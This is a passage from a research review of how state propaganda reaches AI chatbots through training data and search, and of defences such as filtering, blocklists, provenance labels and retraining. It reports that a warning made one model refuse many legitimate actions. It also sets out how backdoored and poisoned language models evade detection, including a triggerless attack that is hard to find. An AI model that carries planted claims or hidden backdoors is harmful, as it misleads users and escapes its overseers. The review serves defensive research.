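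Demos also concluded that the foundation had set up its websites for AI systems to read, partly because 98% of the pages Demos checked let AI crawlers extract unlimited text. But most websites allow this by default, and few misinformation sites opt out, as the earlier comparison of robots.txt files showed. flyingpenguin's blog post *Haversack of RAG* accepts that chatbots go along with leading questions about invented stories roughly one time in six, but argues that this does not show that Russia rigged the sites for AI.

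NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test that the American broadcaster ran with NewsGuard in July. They asked six chatbots two English questions about each of 15 recent false stories from Russia, China and Iran, for a total of 180 answers. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if its opening, analysis and conclusion were all correct.

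NPR also entered the same questions into four search engines for comparison. The chatbots left false stories unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did. The AI summaries that some search engines show above their results left them unchallenged more often than the ordinary results did. A chatbot that is wrong a quarter of the time may therefore still be better than what many people would use instead.

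In September, the Armenian news outlet CivilNet tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude on seven stories that propagandists had used before Armenia's June election (Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan, 2026, *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia*). CivilNet wrote three prompts for each story: a neutral question, a leading question that assumed the story was true, and an instruction to play a role, such as a pro-Russian analyst, and write an article based on the story. It gave each chatbot every prompt twice each in Armenian, Russian and English, collecting 504 answers. Two language models scored the answers, and CivilNet's fact-checkers reviewed the scores. The chatbots produced propaganda in response to 7.2% of neutral questions, 4.2% of leading questions and 53.3% of role-play instructions.

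The Global Disinformation Index found the highest rate of repeated claims in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). It deliberately chose false or contested claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted but mainstream media had hardly covered, and collected 128 answers about them from each of two models. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral Large in 71%.

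The largest audit, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), appeared in November. The study, for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, analysed 18,263 answers about Latvia's parliamentary election from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search service and Google's AI Overviews. The researchers asked 54 questions in Latvian, Russian and English over ten weeks around the vote on 3 October, according to *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (Propastop, 2026), an article on an Estonian blog about propaganda. Sources owned or influenced by hostile states appeared in 34.6% of the Russian answers, 9.8% of the English ones and 4.0% of the Latvian ones. The Pravda network accounted for 1% of these citations. Openly Russian institutions, such as the foreign ministry and the state outlet Sputnik, appeared much more often.

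| Audit | Chatbots or models | Questions | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 10 | About 15 false stories from the Pravda network | At least 150 | 33% repeated the false claim |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, April 2025 | 4 | 13, in English | 416 | 5% supported the false claim; 8% linked to the Pravda network |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | 4 | 15, in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish | 300 | 18% cited a Russian state-attributed source |
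| Miller and colleagues, July 2026 | 5 | About 50 narratives from one Russian outlet | 3,000 | 17% did what the operation wanted; 31% gave no warning about the source |
| NPR, July 2026 | 6 | 30, in English | 180 | About 75% debunked the false story |
| Hovhannisyan and colleagues, September 2026 | 4 | 21, in Armenian, Russian and English | 504 | Propaganda in 7% (neutral), 4% (leading) and 53% (role-play) |
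| GDI, October 2026 | 2 | About claims with little or no mainstream coverage | 256 | 70% (Claude) and 71% (Mistral) repeated the claim |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, November 2026 | 4 | 54, in Latvian, Russian and English | 18,263 | 34.6% (Russian), 9.8% (English) and 4.0% (Latvian) cited a hostile-state source |

### Why the rates differ

The audits count different things. GDI counted an answer as repeating a claim even if the chatbot attributed the claim to someone and cast doubt on it. When GDI asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not, Claude reported the Russian defence ministry's announcement and added that it could find no independent confirmation. GDI counted this reasonable answer as a repetition. By its count, 70% of Claude's answers about such claims and 71% of Mistral's repeated the claim. Of those repetitions, 28% of Claude's and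 48% of Mistral's presented the claim as true, or about 20% and 34% of all their answers about such claims.

A citation is even weaker evidence of whether the answer is true. In the Latvian audit, answers to factual questions were mostly accurate. In an example from Propastop, Claude cited Russia's Central Election Commission to describe Latvia's electoral system, which Latvian official sources also explain. The researchers were more concerned that chatbots made such sources look trustworthy. Only 5.4% of answers that cited the most frequently used hostile state media identified them as such. Counting links can also miss propaganda. In GDI's test, Claude searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations, so the researchers had to infer some of its sources from the text.

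The choice of topics can matter more than the choice of chatbot. In CivilNet's audit, chatbots gave 12 wrong answers to neutral questions, and 11 of them concerned the same story, about celebrities who had supposedly criticised the prime minister. The error rate on neutral questions was 46% (11 of 24) for this story and about 0.7% (1 in 144) for the other six stories together. Without this story, CivilNet could have reported that chatbots almost never repeat Armenian disinformation in response to neutral questions.

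The effect of a question's wording depends on what the audit counts. ISD counted citations of Russian state-attributed sources and found them in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased ones and 24% of answers to what it called malicious ones. One malicious prompt, written as if by a journalist, asked for a list of war crimes by Ukrainians. To answer it, a chatbot has to find sources that allege such crimes, and Russian state media do so constantly. CivilNet counted propaganda in the answers themselves and found slightly less of it when questions were leading than when they were neutral. CivilNet suggests that models detect an openly false premise more easily, although the difference is only about five answers.

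CivilNet's role-play prompts tested how readily chatbots help people produce propaganda. A person who tells a chatbot to write as a pro-Russian analyst wants propaganda and knows what it is, so the 53.3% rate is weak evidence of what chatbots tell people who want to know what happened.

The Latvian audit collected 18,263 answers by asking 54 questions about 28 times each per language and chatbot. Its figures are therefore precise for those questions, but other questions might produce very different rates. Hostile sources appeared in as many as 80% of answers to the question of whether Latvia discriminates against Russian speakers. Repetition is still useful because answers to the same question vary. GDI asked Mistral about Volnoye eight times, and the answers ranged from finding no evidence of a Russian takeover to presenting it as fact.

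Chatbot rankings also change from one audit to the next. In ISD's audit, Gemini cited the fewest Russian state sources and ChatGPT cited the most. Gemini also did best in Re:Baltica's *Experiment* (2025), a small Latvian test of five chatbots with four questions. A year later, it did worst in the Latvian election audit, with hostile sources in 57.5% of its Russian answers, compared with 16.8% for OpenAI's search service. The companies change their products often, sometimes during an audit. Shortly before the Latvian election, Claude almost completely stopped citing Sputnik Latvia and the news agency RIA Novosti.

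### Differences between languages

The Latvian audit is strong evidence that a question's language affects which sources a chatbot uses, because the researchers asked the same questions in Russian, English and Latvian. Answers in Russian cited hostile sources more often than answers in Latvian on 52 of the 54 questions. About half of the Russian rate depends on a judgement about influence rather than ownership. The most frequently cited source was bb.lv, a Russian-language outlet in Latvia that the researchers assessed as following Kremlin narratives. When they counted only sources owned by hostile states, the rates fell to 17.8% in Russian, 6.6% in English and 1.4% in Latvian, but the gap between the languages remained large.

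A similar audit of 13,476 answers about Sweden's parliamentary election found hostile sources in 20.9% of answers in Russian and 0.1% of those in Swedish. The rate was below 1% in Arabic and Somali, which are also minority languages in Sweden, so the problem is specific to Russian. The simplest explanation is that a chatbot searches in the user's language, and the Russian state and outlets sympathetic to it publish a great deal in Russian.

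Other audits also found more false claims in Russian. *AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025) tested ten chatbots in seven languages and found failure rates above 50% in Russian and Chinese, counting non-answers as failures. European Leadership Network's *The AI lens of cognitive warfare* reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek was entirely accurate in English and Ukrainian but endorsed Kremlin terminology in 29% of its Russian answers. Alice, the chatbot of the Russian company Yandex, endorsed Kremlin propaganda in 86% of its Russian answers and refused to answer 86% of the same questions in English. ISD, which did not test Russian, found little difference between the five languages it tested. Spanish and Italian answers cited Russian state sources 12 times out of 60, and French and German answers 9 times.

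The evidence on smaller languages conflicts. Sadeghi (2025), in *AI and Data Voids*, cites tests by The Times and a Nordic research group in which chatbots were particularly likely to cite Pravda articles in Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian, languages in which reliable text was scarcer. However, the rate for Swedish in 2026 was 0.1%. The chatbots may have improved since the earlier tests, or there may have been plenty of reliable Swedish pages about Sweden's election.

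Training can also make a model's answers differ between languages. Waight and colleagues found that models answered questions about China's government and leaders more favourably in Chinese than in English, as NPR notes, and they found the same pattern for other countries with little media freedom. Li and colleagues studied retrieval and found that systems that drew on state media gave less factual answers and contradicted themselves more between languages, especially if the outlets were aimed at foreign audiences.

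A fact-checker's refutation in one language may therefore not help people who ask a chatbot in another. Chatbots can sometimes find and use refutations across languages, however. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that for some conspiracy theories the only existing debunk was in Turkish, and that the chatbot had found it and summarised it in its answer.

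### The dispute over grooming and data voids

NewsGuard and its critics disagree partly over terms. Grooming refers to what a publisher is trying to do and a data void to a lack of other material on a subject, so both can be present in the same case. NewsGuard has used both explanations. Its co-chief executive, Crovitz, blamed data voids in the commentary *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*.

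*LLMs grooming or data voids?* argues that chatbots cite the Pravda network because they find nothing better, not because of grooming. If flooding the web worked, Pravda links should have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions, but they appeared only when a question matched an obscure story. The network also copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject, so it does not seem to be looking for gaps. The paper's remedy is more reliable coverage of neglected subjects. The researchers also warn that exaggerating the threat helps Russian contractors justify their budgets and can reduce trust in reliable media.

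This argument counts against the idea that volume alone can outweigh good coverage, but an operation can fill gaps without looking for them. If it copies thousands of articles a day, some will be about subjects that nobody else has written about. An operation that had groomed chatbots successfully might therefore produce this pattern, with links appearing only for obscure questions.

Sadeghi argues that propagandists deliberately exploit data voids. One example is Jepp Hansen, a Danish F-16 instructor who Russian state media said was killed in an attack on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih. Denmark's military said it had no such instructor, but several chatbots repeated the story as fact. Before the story appeared, the name rarely came up online except in reference to an obscure 19th-century Danish American immigrant, so the propagandists created the void by inventing the name. Sadeghi agrees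 with the critics that chatbots do well on heavily covered events. When NewsGuard asked about the massacre in Bucha, every chatbot except DeepSeek identified it as a Russian atrocity.

Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) showed in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* that someone can deliberately exploit a data void. They set up 56 voids, published one page for each, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. The page appeared in the answer in 31% of all conditions. When the chatbots cited or used its content, they added a warning only 26.8% of the time. Whether the user sounded sceptical, excited or neutral made no large difference.

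The 31% includes any appearance of the page, even as a bare link, so it does not mean that the chatbot endorsed the content. The questions contained the terms that the pages were about, on the assumption that someone had already prompted the user to look them up. The rate was 42.3% for pages on the more visible websites, and the published figures imply that pages on the least visible sites hardly ever appeared. A propagandist therefore needs a page that search engines will find, but may not need millions of pages.

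Breaking news also creates voids. On 20 October 2026, a fake video accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Texas, of misconduct. AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated its falsehoods, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, which appeared less than two weeks later. That is almost certainly too soon for the tools to have learned the false claims in training.

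Neither explanation fully accounts for the Latvian audit's results. The Pravda network's 1% share and the lack of an increase in hostile citations before the election are evidence against covert grooming as the main cause of those citations. But Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found them most often on well-documented topics, where a shortage of information should not matter. They attribute the citations mainly to how chatbots select sources. The more than threefold difference between Gemini and OpenAI's search service in Russian answers supports this, since both could search the same web. However, a subject can be well documented in Latvian or English and still have few independent pages in Russian, so a shortage of information in that language could be part of the explanation.

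To test whether chatbots would answer differently if the network had never published anything, researchers could remove its pages from the search results and ask the same questions again. NewsGuard's May 2025 audit unintentionally came close to this test. Some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but still repeated the stories, now with links to other Russian propaganda sites, so the network was evidently not essential for those stories. GDI excluded a list of propaganda sites from Claude's searches, but had too few answers to show whether this reduced agreement with the claims.

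Researchers could measure the effect of the lack of reliable coverage by leaving the propaganda in place and adding reliable articles on a randomly chosen half of the neglected subjects. If false answers became rarer for that half, the lack of coverage would be at least partly responsible. They could also test whether mass publication matters by comparing the effect of one copy of a false story with that of a hundred. Asking every question with web search on and again with it off would separate what a model learned in training from what it found online. None of these tests would show what the network's operators intended, which would require evidence from the operators themselves.

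### A debunked story that chatbots affirmed

CivilNet's story about celebrities might at first seem to show that a debunk can plant a claim. In March 2026, videos on social media seemed to show the rock singers Dave Mustaine of Megadeth and Dani Filth of Cradle of Filth criticising Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan. CivilNet's fact-checkers found that the videos had been faked using genuine footage, and published a debunk. Months later, they asked the four chatbots whether internationally renowned artists had criticised Pashinyan, and the chatbots said yes in 11 of 24 answers.

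However, the answers that CivilNet quotes do not repeat the story in the videos. Claude named Serj Tankian, the Armenian-American singer of System of a Down, and Gemini named the musician Arto Tunçboyacıyan and the actress Sati Spivakova. A chatbot that had picked up the claim from the debunk would more likely have named Mustaine and Filth, whom a fact-check of the videos would almost certainly mention. The chatbots seem instead to have guessed which artists might have commented on Armenian politics.

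The question also covered much more than the two fake videos. Many prime ministers have been criticised by a well-known artist, so a model with no information about the videos might still answer yes. CivilNet could not find any criticism by the people the chatbots named, but proving that no renowned artist has ever criticised Pashinyan is harder than proving that two videos are fake. Some of the 11 answers could therefore be right that a renowned artist had criticised him but wrong about who it was.

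If the story did influence the answers, it could have reached the chatbots through the debunk, the original posts, or articles that repeated the posts as true. CivilNet did not ask the question before the videos appeared, or between their appearance and the debunk, so there is no earlier rate for comparison. It also did not compare similar stories with and without debunks. The training data of some models may have ended before March, in which case the videos and the debunk could have affected them only through search.

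More detailed data from the same audit could help identify the cause of the false answers. CivilNet's article links to an Armenian version of the debunk. If the Armenian version had been the main cause, false answers should have been more common in Armenian than in Russian or English, unless the chatbots carried the claim over from one language to another. A list of the pages each chatbot retrieved would be even more informative, especially if it showed that a chatbot had retrieved the debunk and still confirmed the claim.

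The case is compatible with the worry that refutations help least with open questions. Someone who asks whether Dave Mustaine criticised Pashinyan will probably get an answer based on the fact-check, because the question contains the details of the fake. A question about "renowned artists" may not lead to the fact-check. If so, the fact-check would have failed to prevent the false answers but would not have caused them.

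Other evidence suggests that fact-checks usually improve chatbots' answers. NPR reports that Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and other researchers found that having fact-checking articles in the training data may greatly improve models' performance on questions about false stories. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) found that chatbots with web search relied heavily on fact-checking sites. Consistent with this, the 96 answers about three widely debunked claims contained no Pravda links, although newspapers also tend to cover such claims most.

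## Tests of filtering, provenance and correction

Developers can try to keep false text out of training data, keep it out of search results, or repair a model that has already learned it. Honest fact-checks complicate all three, because they contain the false claim but are worth keeping.

### Filtering by domain

*TildeOpen LLM* describes a model for 34 European languages whose developers filtered out propaganda. They first removed pages in every language from domains on public and custom blocklists, including the Pravda network and outlets under EU sanctions. They still found strong anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text, so they used software to sort the Russian documents into 200 topics by vocabulary and deleted the topics whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

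The topic filter removes text by subject, regardless of what it asserts. A Russian-language fact-check of a story about the war uses much the same vocabulary as the story, so the filter would probably delete both. *TildeOpen LLM* defends the filter by arguing that most Russian text on the war reflects the state's view, because Russian law punishes public opposition to the war with up to 15 years in prison. That argument does not apply to exiled Russian media or to fact-checkers who write in Russian from Latvia or Ukraine.

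It is unclear whether either stage made the model less likely to repeat propaganda. The developers tested its grammar, reading comprehension, general knowledge and translation, but not its political bias. They could not afford to train a comparison model without the filters. They warn that their model may still produce Russian propaganda.

A blocklist also misses copies on other sites, which made up most of the Chinese state media text that Waight and colleagues found in a training corpus. It would miss altered copies of Wikipedia on new domains too. In smaller languages, a model can train on a missed page more than once, because developers sometimes repeat text to balance the languages. TildeOpen's developers used their Latvian data 2.35 times on average.

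A blocklist of propaganda sites normally removes assertions of a false claim but keeps the honest fact-checks that refute it. If models respond to the ratio of true to false statements about a subject, as experiments by Churina and colleagues suggest, this should help even though the fact-checks still repeat the claim. But if a refutation can plant a claim on its own, blocking propaganda sites will not prevent that.

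### Excluding or outweighing sites in search

GDI tested a search blocklist by excluding 191 sites from Claude's results. These sites appeared in the results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and 1 of 34 with it. The number of answers that agreed with the false or contested claim was similar, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample was too small to detect anything but a large effect. If 13 answers had agreed without the list, the number would have had to fall to about 5 for the difference to be statistically significant.

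If excluding sites doesn't change the answers, it is likely because other sites carry the same claim or because the model accepts the premise of a question when it finds nothing that contradicts it. GDI had chosen claims with little or no mainstream coverage, so removing the propaganda probably left few reliable pages to take its place.

NewsGuard's *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian ‘Infection’* (2025) describes a system that restricts a model to publishers NewsGuard rates as reliable. When a question or answer matches a false claim in NewsGuard's database, the system also gives the model NewsGuard's debunk to use in its response. NewsGuard tested the system with 30 prompts about false claims from Russian influence operations. The ten leading chatbots repeated the claims 20% of the time, while NewsGuard's system never did.

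This suggests that a refutation helps when the model reads it while answering, even though the refutation repeats the false claim. However, NewsGuard sells both datasets, and the test used claims it had already debunked. The system might do much worse on new stories that NewsGuard has not yet debunked. NewsGuard also did not report how the same model performed with only one of the datasets or with neither. Even with no errors in 30 prompts, the true error rate could be as high as about 10%.

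Another option is to leave the propaganda in the results and rely on the model to judge the sources. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of tables from different sources, with conflicting facts about invented people, buildings and other subjects. The models generally preferred government agencies, followed by newspapers, then individuals and social media accounts. But the researchers had invented all the sources, so the models were relying on names that sounded official. A sham institute or a propaganda site with a newspaper's name could benefit from the same preference.

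Repetition could also override the preference. When the researchers showed a social media account's table twice, every model favoured it over the government agency's. When they showed the table once and attributed it to two accounts, the models still favoured the agency, so repeating the text mattered more than adding a source. Telling models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. Finetuning a small model and prompting it to consider credibility reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%.

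Schuster and colleagues point out that removing duplicates would also have worked in their simple setting, but real search results contain reworded and translated copies that are harder to detect. A model could therefore follow many copies of a false story over a single fact-check, even if it prefers the fact-checker as a source.

Ratings of real outlets also have limits, because an established outlet can publish a false story, as the Belgian station Radio Prima did with the supposed phone call from Zelensky. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) argues that source ratings should not decide a fact-checking model's verdict, partly because people can reasonably dispute the ratings.

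A model may act on a text even when it recognises that the text is unreliable. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed five models 196 false notices about matters such as payments, passwords and schedules. The models rated each notice's credibility and then received a request to act on it. They took the harmful action in 27% to 99% of the cases where they had rated the notice untrustworthy.

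A simple advance warning significantly reduced harmful actions in four of the five models. Warnings that also contained examples of misleading text and refutations of them did no better. The warnings could make models too cautious. In Gemini 3.6 Flash, the simple warning reduced harmful actions from 29% to 7%, but it also reduced legitimate actions from 89% to 48%.

### Source labels in training

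If a model could learn which sources are reliable, it might absorb less from unreliable ones during training. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this on a small scale in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They gave famous people invented aliases and finetuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on definitions of the aliases and on questions and answers about them. Each definition started with one of two random strings, which served as source labels. Definitions with the first label always agreed with the answers, while those with the second never did.

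The researchers then trained the model on definitions of new aliases, without any questions or answers. The model relied more on the new definitions that carried the reliable label, although nothing in this round showed which definitions were correct. Its training loss was essentially the same for both kinds, so it had learned to predict them equally well. A model can therefore learn the words of a statement without relying on it to answer questions.

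The effect was small, and it is unclear how well it would carry over to real training. It weakened when the researchers used a larger batch of examples for each parameter update, although the model's overall performance also fell. In one test, the model used definitions with a label it had never seen even better than those with the reliable label, and the researchers could not explain why. If this also happens with web pages, a propagandist could escape a bad reputation by moving to a new domain.

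Krasheninnikov and colleagues also ran a small experiment on denials, replacing the random labels with "is" and "is not" and skipping the first round of training. When asked directly who an alias referred to, the model was more likely to name the person from an "is" statement than from an "is not" statement. But for questions about the person, such as which country they had lived in, "is" statements had no such advantage. This fits the concern that a denial helps less when a question involves the claim only indirectly. However, the model may have learned too little from either kind of statement to answer the indirect questions.

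On the web, a page's address could serve as a source label. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) found that models learned more efficiently when each training document began with its address. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained this way on 60 billion tokens matched one trained without addresses on 100 billion, while quality scores and topic labels made no noticeable difference. But the first study also tested scrambled addresses and concluded that such labels mainly group documents by source, so the models may not have used an outlet's reputation.

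Adding labels can also make a model worse at inferring the nature of a text from a short excerpt, as *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) showed using artificial languages.

These studies were about efficiency and general performance, not resistance to false claims. An address might work like a successful warning and tie a claim to the site that published it. But the Pravda network publishes the same stories on many domains, which would weaken the tie. Addresses might help more with fact-checks, because a model could learn that pages from a fact-checking site often quote claims to deny them. Researchers could test this by training two models on the same mix of propaganda and fact-checks, one with addresses and one without, then questioning both without showing them an address.

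### Signatures and machine-readable verdicts

A web address shows where a crawler found a page, but the text may have come from somewhere else. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, maintains a standard for recording where a file came from. The standard is used mainly for images, video and audio. The publisher's software calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the file and whether it has changed since.

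A valid signature does not make the content true. TigerWeb could put a genuine signature on every article in the Pravda network. Signatures are more useful against impersonation, such as the fake BR24 video about stolen aquarium fish. Even then, a missing signature is suspicious only if the real broadcaster signs all its videos.

ClaimReview is a standard set of labels that a publisher adds to a page's code to record a fact-checker's verdict. It has separate fields for the claim, who made it and how the fact-checker rated it, so software can read the verdict even if the page shows it only as a coloured stamp. But any site can add these labels, including one that publishes fake fact-checks. Google announced in 2025 that it would stop showing ClaimReview verdicts in ordinary search results, which gave publishers less reason to add them.

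Neither signatures nor ClaimReview labels are likely to survive the usual preparation of training data. Text extraction normally discards the page code that holds ClaimReview labels. It also changes the content, so a signature on the original file no longer matches. Commercial developers rarely publish enough detail to show whether they make exceptions. Common Crawl's raw files preserve the page code, so a developer could recover the labels from them.

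Putting a fact-check's ClaimReview verdict above the article may have little effect, because similar warnings did not stop the models in Slocum and colleagues' experiments from learning plausible claims. A more promising option is to turn each label into a question about the claim and an answer that rejects it, much like the training pairs that Raza and colleagues used successfully. A search tool could also attach the verdict to every excerpt from a fact-check, so that the model would never read the claim without it.

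### Finding planted content in a finished model

Most research on detecting poisoned models is about backdoors. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), backdoors are hard to find because the model behaves normally under almost all conditions. For *ToxScreen* (2026), Hughes, Xing and colleagues created about 800 backdoored models to test whether someone could find the trigger without the training data or a clean copy of the model.

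The researchers' most successful method was to try about 24,000 candidate tokens and rank them by how often each caused the unwanted behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. But they had put the trigger on the list themselves. A real investigator might not think of it, especially if it were a long phrase.

One attack, closer to propaganda than the others, made models write negatively about Elon Musk whenever he came up, without needing a trigger word. Across the six models, the most effective version for each worked in 55% to 100% of the answers that discussed him. Hughes and colleagues consider this the stealthiest attack in their collection, because a search for trigger words cannot find it and an investigator must first suspect that Musk is the target. A planted claim about a politician is hard to find for the same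 reasons.

General benchmarks are of limited help. The backdoored models' scores on TruthfulQA differed from those of matched clean models by up to 10%, but investigators need a clean model to make this comparison. Scores can also fall for other reasons. In an experiment by Tian and Rizoiu, a model trained on false statements about capital cities lost 4.39 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but a model trained on true statements lost only 0.31 points less.

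Tests that only compare the probabilities a model assigns to two answers can miss false claims in what the model writes. Some of Tian and Rizoiu's models wrote that the false capital was correct even though they assigned a higher probability to the true one.

Alber and colleagues, who had planted medical misinformation in training data, checked the model's output instead. Their software extracted medical statements from each answer and compared them with a knowledge graph, a database of relationships such as which drug treats which disease. The software marked an answer as potentially harmful if the database did not support one of its statements. It caught 91.9% of harmful passages, with an F1 score of 85.7%. These figures imply that about one in five of the passages it marked was not harmful.

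Such a check works whether a false claim came from training, search or the model's guesswork, but it needs a reliable database. Medicine has large ones, but no database could immediately list the causes of recent accidents or everything a politician owns. A similar check for news would therefore mark many true reports as suspect. If the check ignored negation, it could also reject an answer that correctly denied a false story.

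### Whether only retraining can repair a model

The evidence for DFRLab's view that only a full retrain can repair a model is strongest for backdoors. Microsoft cites Anthropic research in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove them. Hughes and colleagues tried to remove backdoors by deleting parts of the model. Deleting half of certain components reduced the success rate of an attack on refusals from about 21% to between 7% and 10%, but it also cut the models' MMLU scores by about a quarter. For an attack that made responses negative, deleting 90% of the components reduced MMLU scores to chance and made the attack more successful.

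A specific false claim is easier to correct if the developer knows about it. Training on true statements restored the correct capitals in Tian and Rizoiu's models, although some of the models then did worse at decisions based on those facts. Slocum and colleagues used synthetic document finetuning to plant false claims. The same method might also correct them if the documents stated the truth, especially since the model may already have seen genuine text that supports it.

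This kind of repair costs far less than fully retraining the model, but developers would have to identify each claim, generate documents about it and check for side effects. That is practical for a few important falsehoods but not for the thousands of stories in the Pravda network or for a general slant in how a model describes the war.

Retraining could address many claims at once, but the new model could learn the same claims again unless the developer first removes the harmful text. DFRLab therefore recommends auditing archives such as Common Crawl before training. It is particularly concerned about smaller developers and those who release open models, because they rely more on public data and are less likely to filter it rigorously.

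### What fact-checkers could change

The experiments described so far did not compare different ways of writing the same fact-check. Some used other kinds of text but still have implications for fact-checkers. Other advice for fact-checkers is based only on how models and search tools process text.

| Possible change | Evidence from language models |
|---|---|
| Describe what happened in new words, instead of changing one detail of the false story | Tested in training: the phrase "arrests for arson" taught a small model the false bushfire story even with the correct number |
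| Match the wording of questions that readers are likely to ask | Tested in retrieval, on ordinary web pages: a closer match gave a page more influence on the answer |
| Add scientific references or make the tone more neutral | Tested in retrieval, on ordinary web pages: no effect or less influence |
| Put a general warning above text that supports a false claim | Tested in training: little or no effect for plausible claims |
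| Deny the claim in the same sentence that states it | Untested: would keep the verdict in most short excerpts |
| Write the verdict as text as well as showing it in an image | Untested: would preserve the verdict during text extraction |
| State the true account before the false one | Untested: would make the true account the first answer the model learns from the page |
| Publish in the languages in which the story is spreading | Untested: would give chatbots a reliable source in the user's language |

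Some of these suggestions conflict. The headline "Did foreign saboteurs cut the cables of the Tarnholt bridge?" matches a question readers might ask, but it repeats the claim without denying it. "Corroded steel, not sabotage, brought down the Tarnholt bridge" keeps the important search terms, gives the real cause first and rejects the false one. For an invented scandal, the headline can at least include the denial, as in "The minister does not own a villa in France".

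Refutations seem more likely to help than to harm. The evidence for this is weaker for pretraining than for search, but that alone does not justify blocking training crawlers. A cautious publisher could admit OpenAI's search crawler and block its training crawler, but future models might then train on the false story without the correction.

Fact-checkers could test the wording themselves by randomly assigning articles to their usual format or a new one, then asking several chatbots the same questions before and after publication. The questions should include both open ones, such as "What caused the collapse?", and direct ones, such as "Were saboteurs responsible?" This would mainly measure how the wording affects answers when chatbots search the web, and it would not require anyone to publish new false claims.
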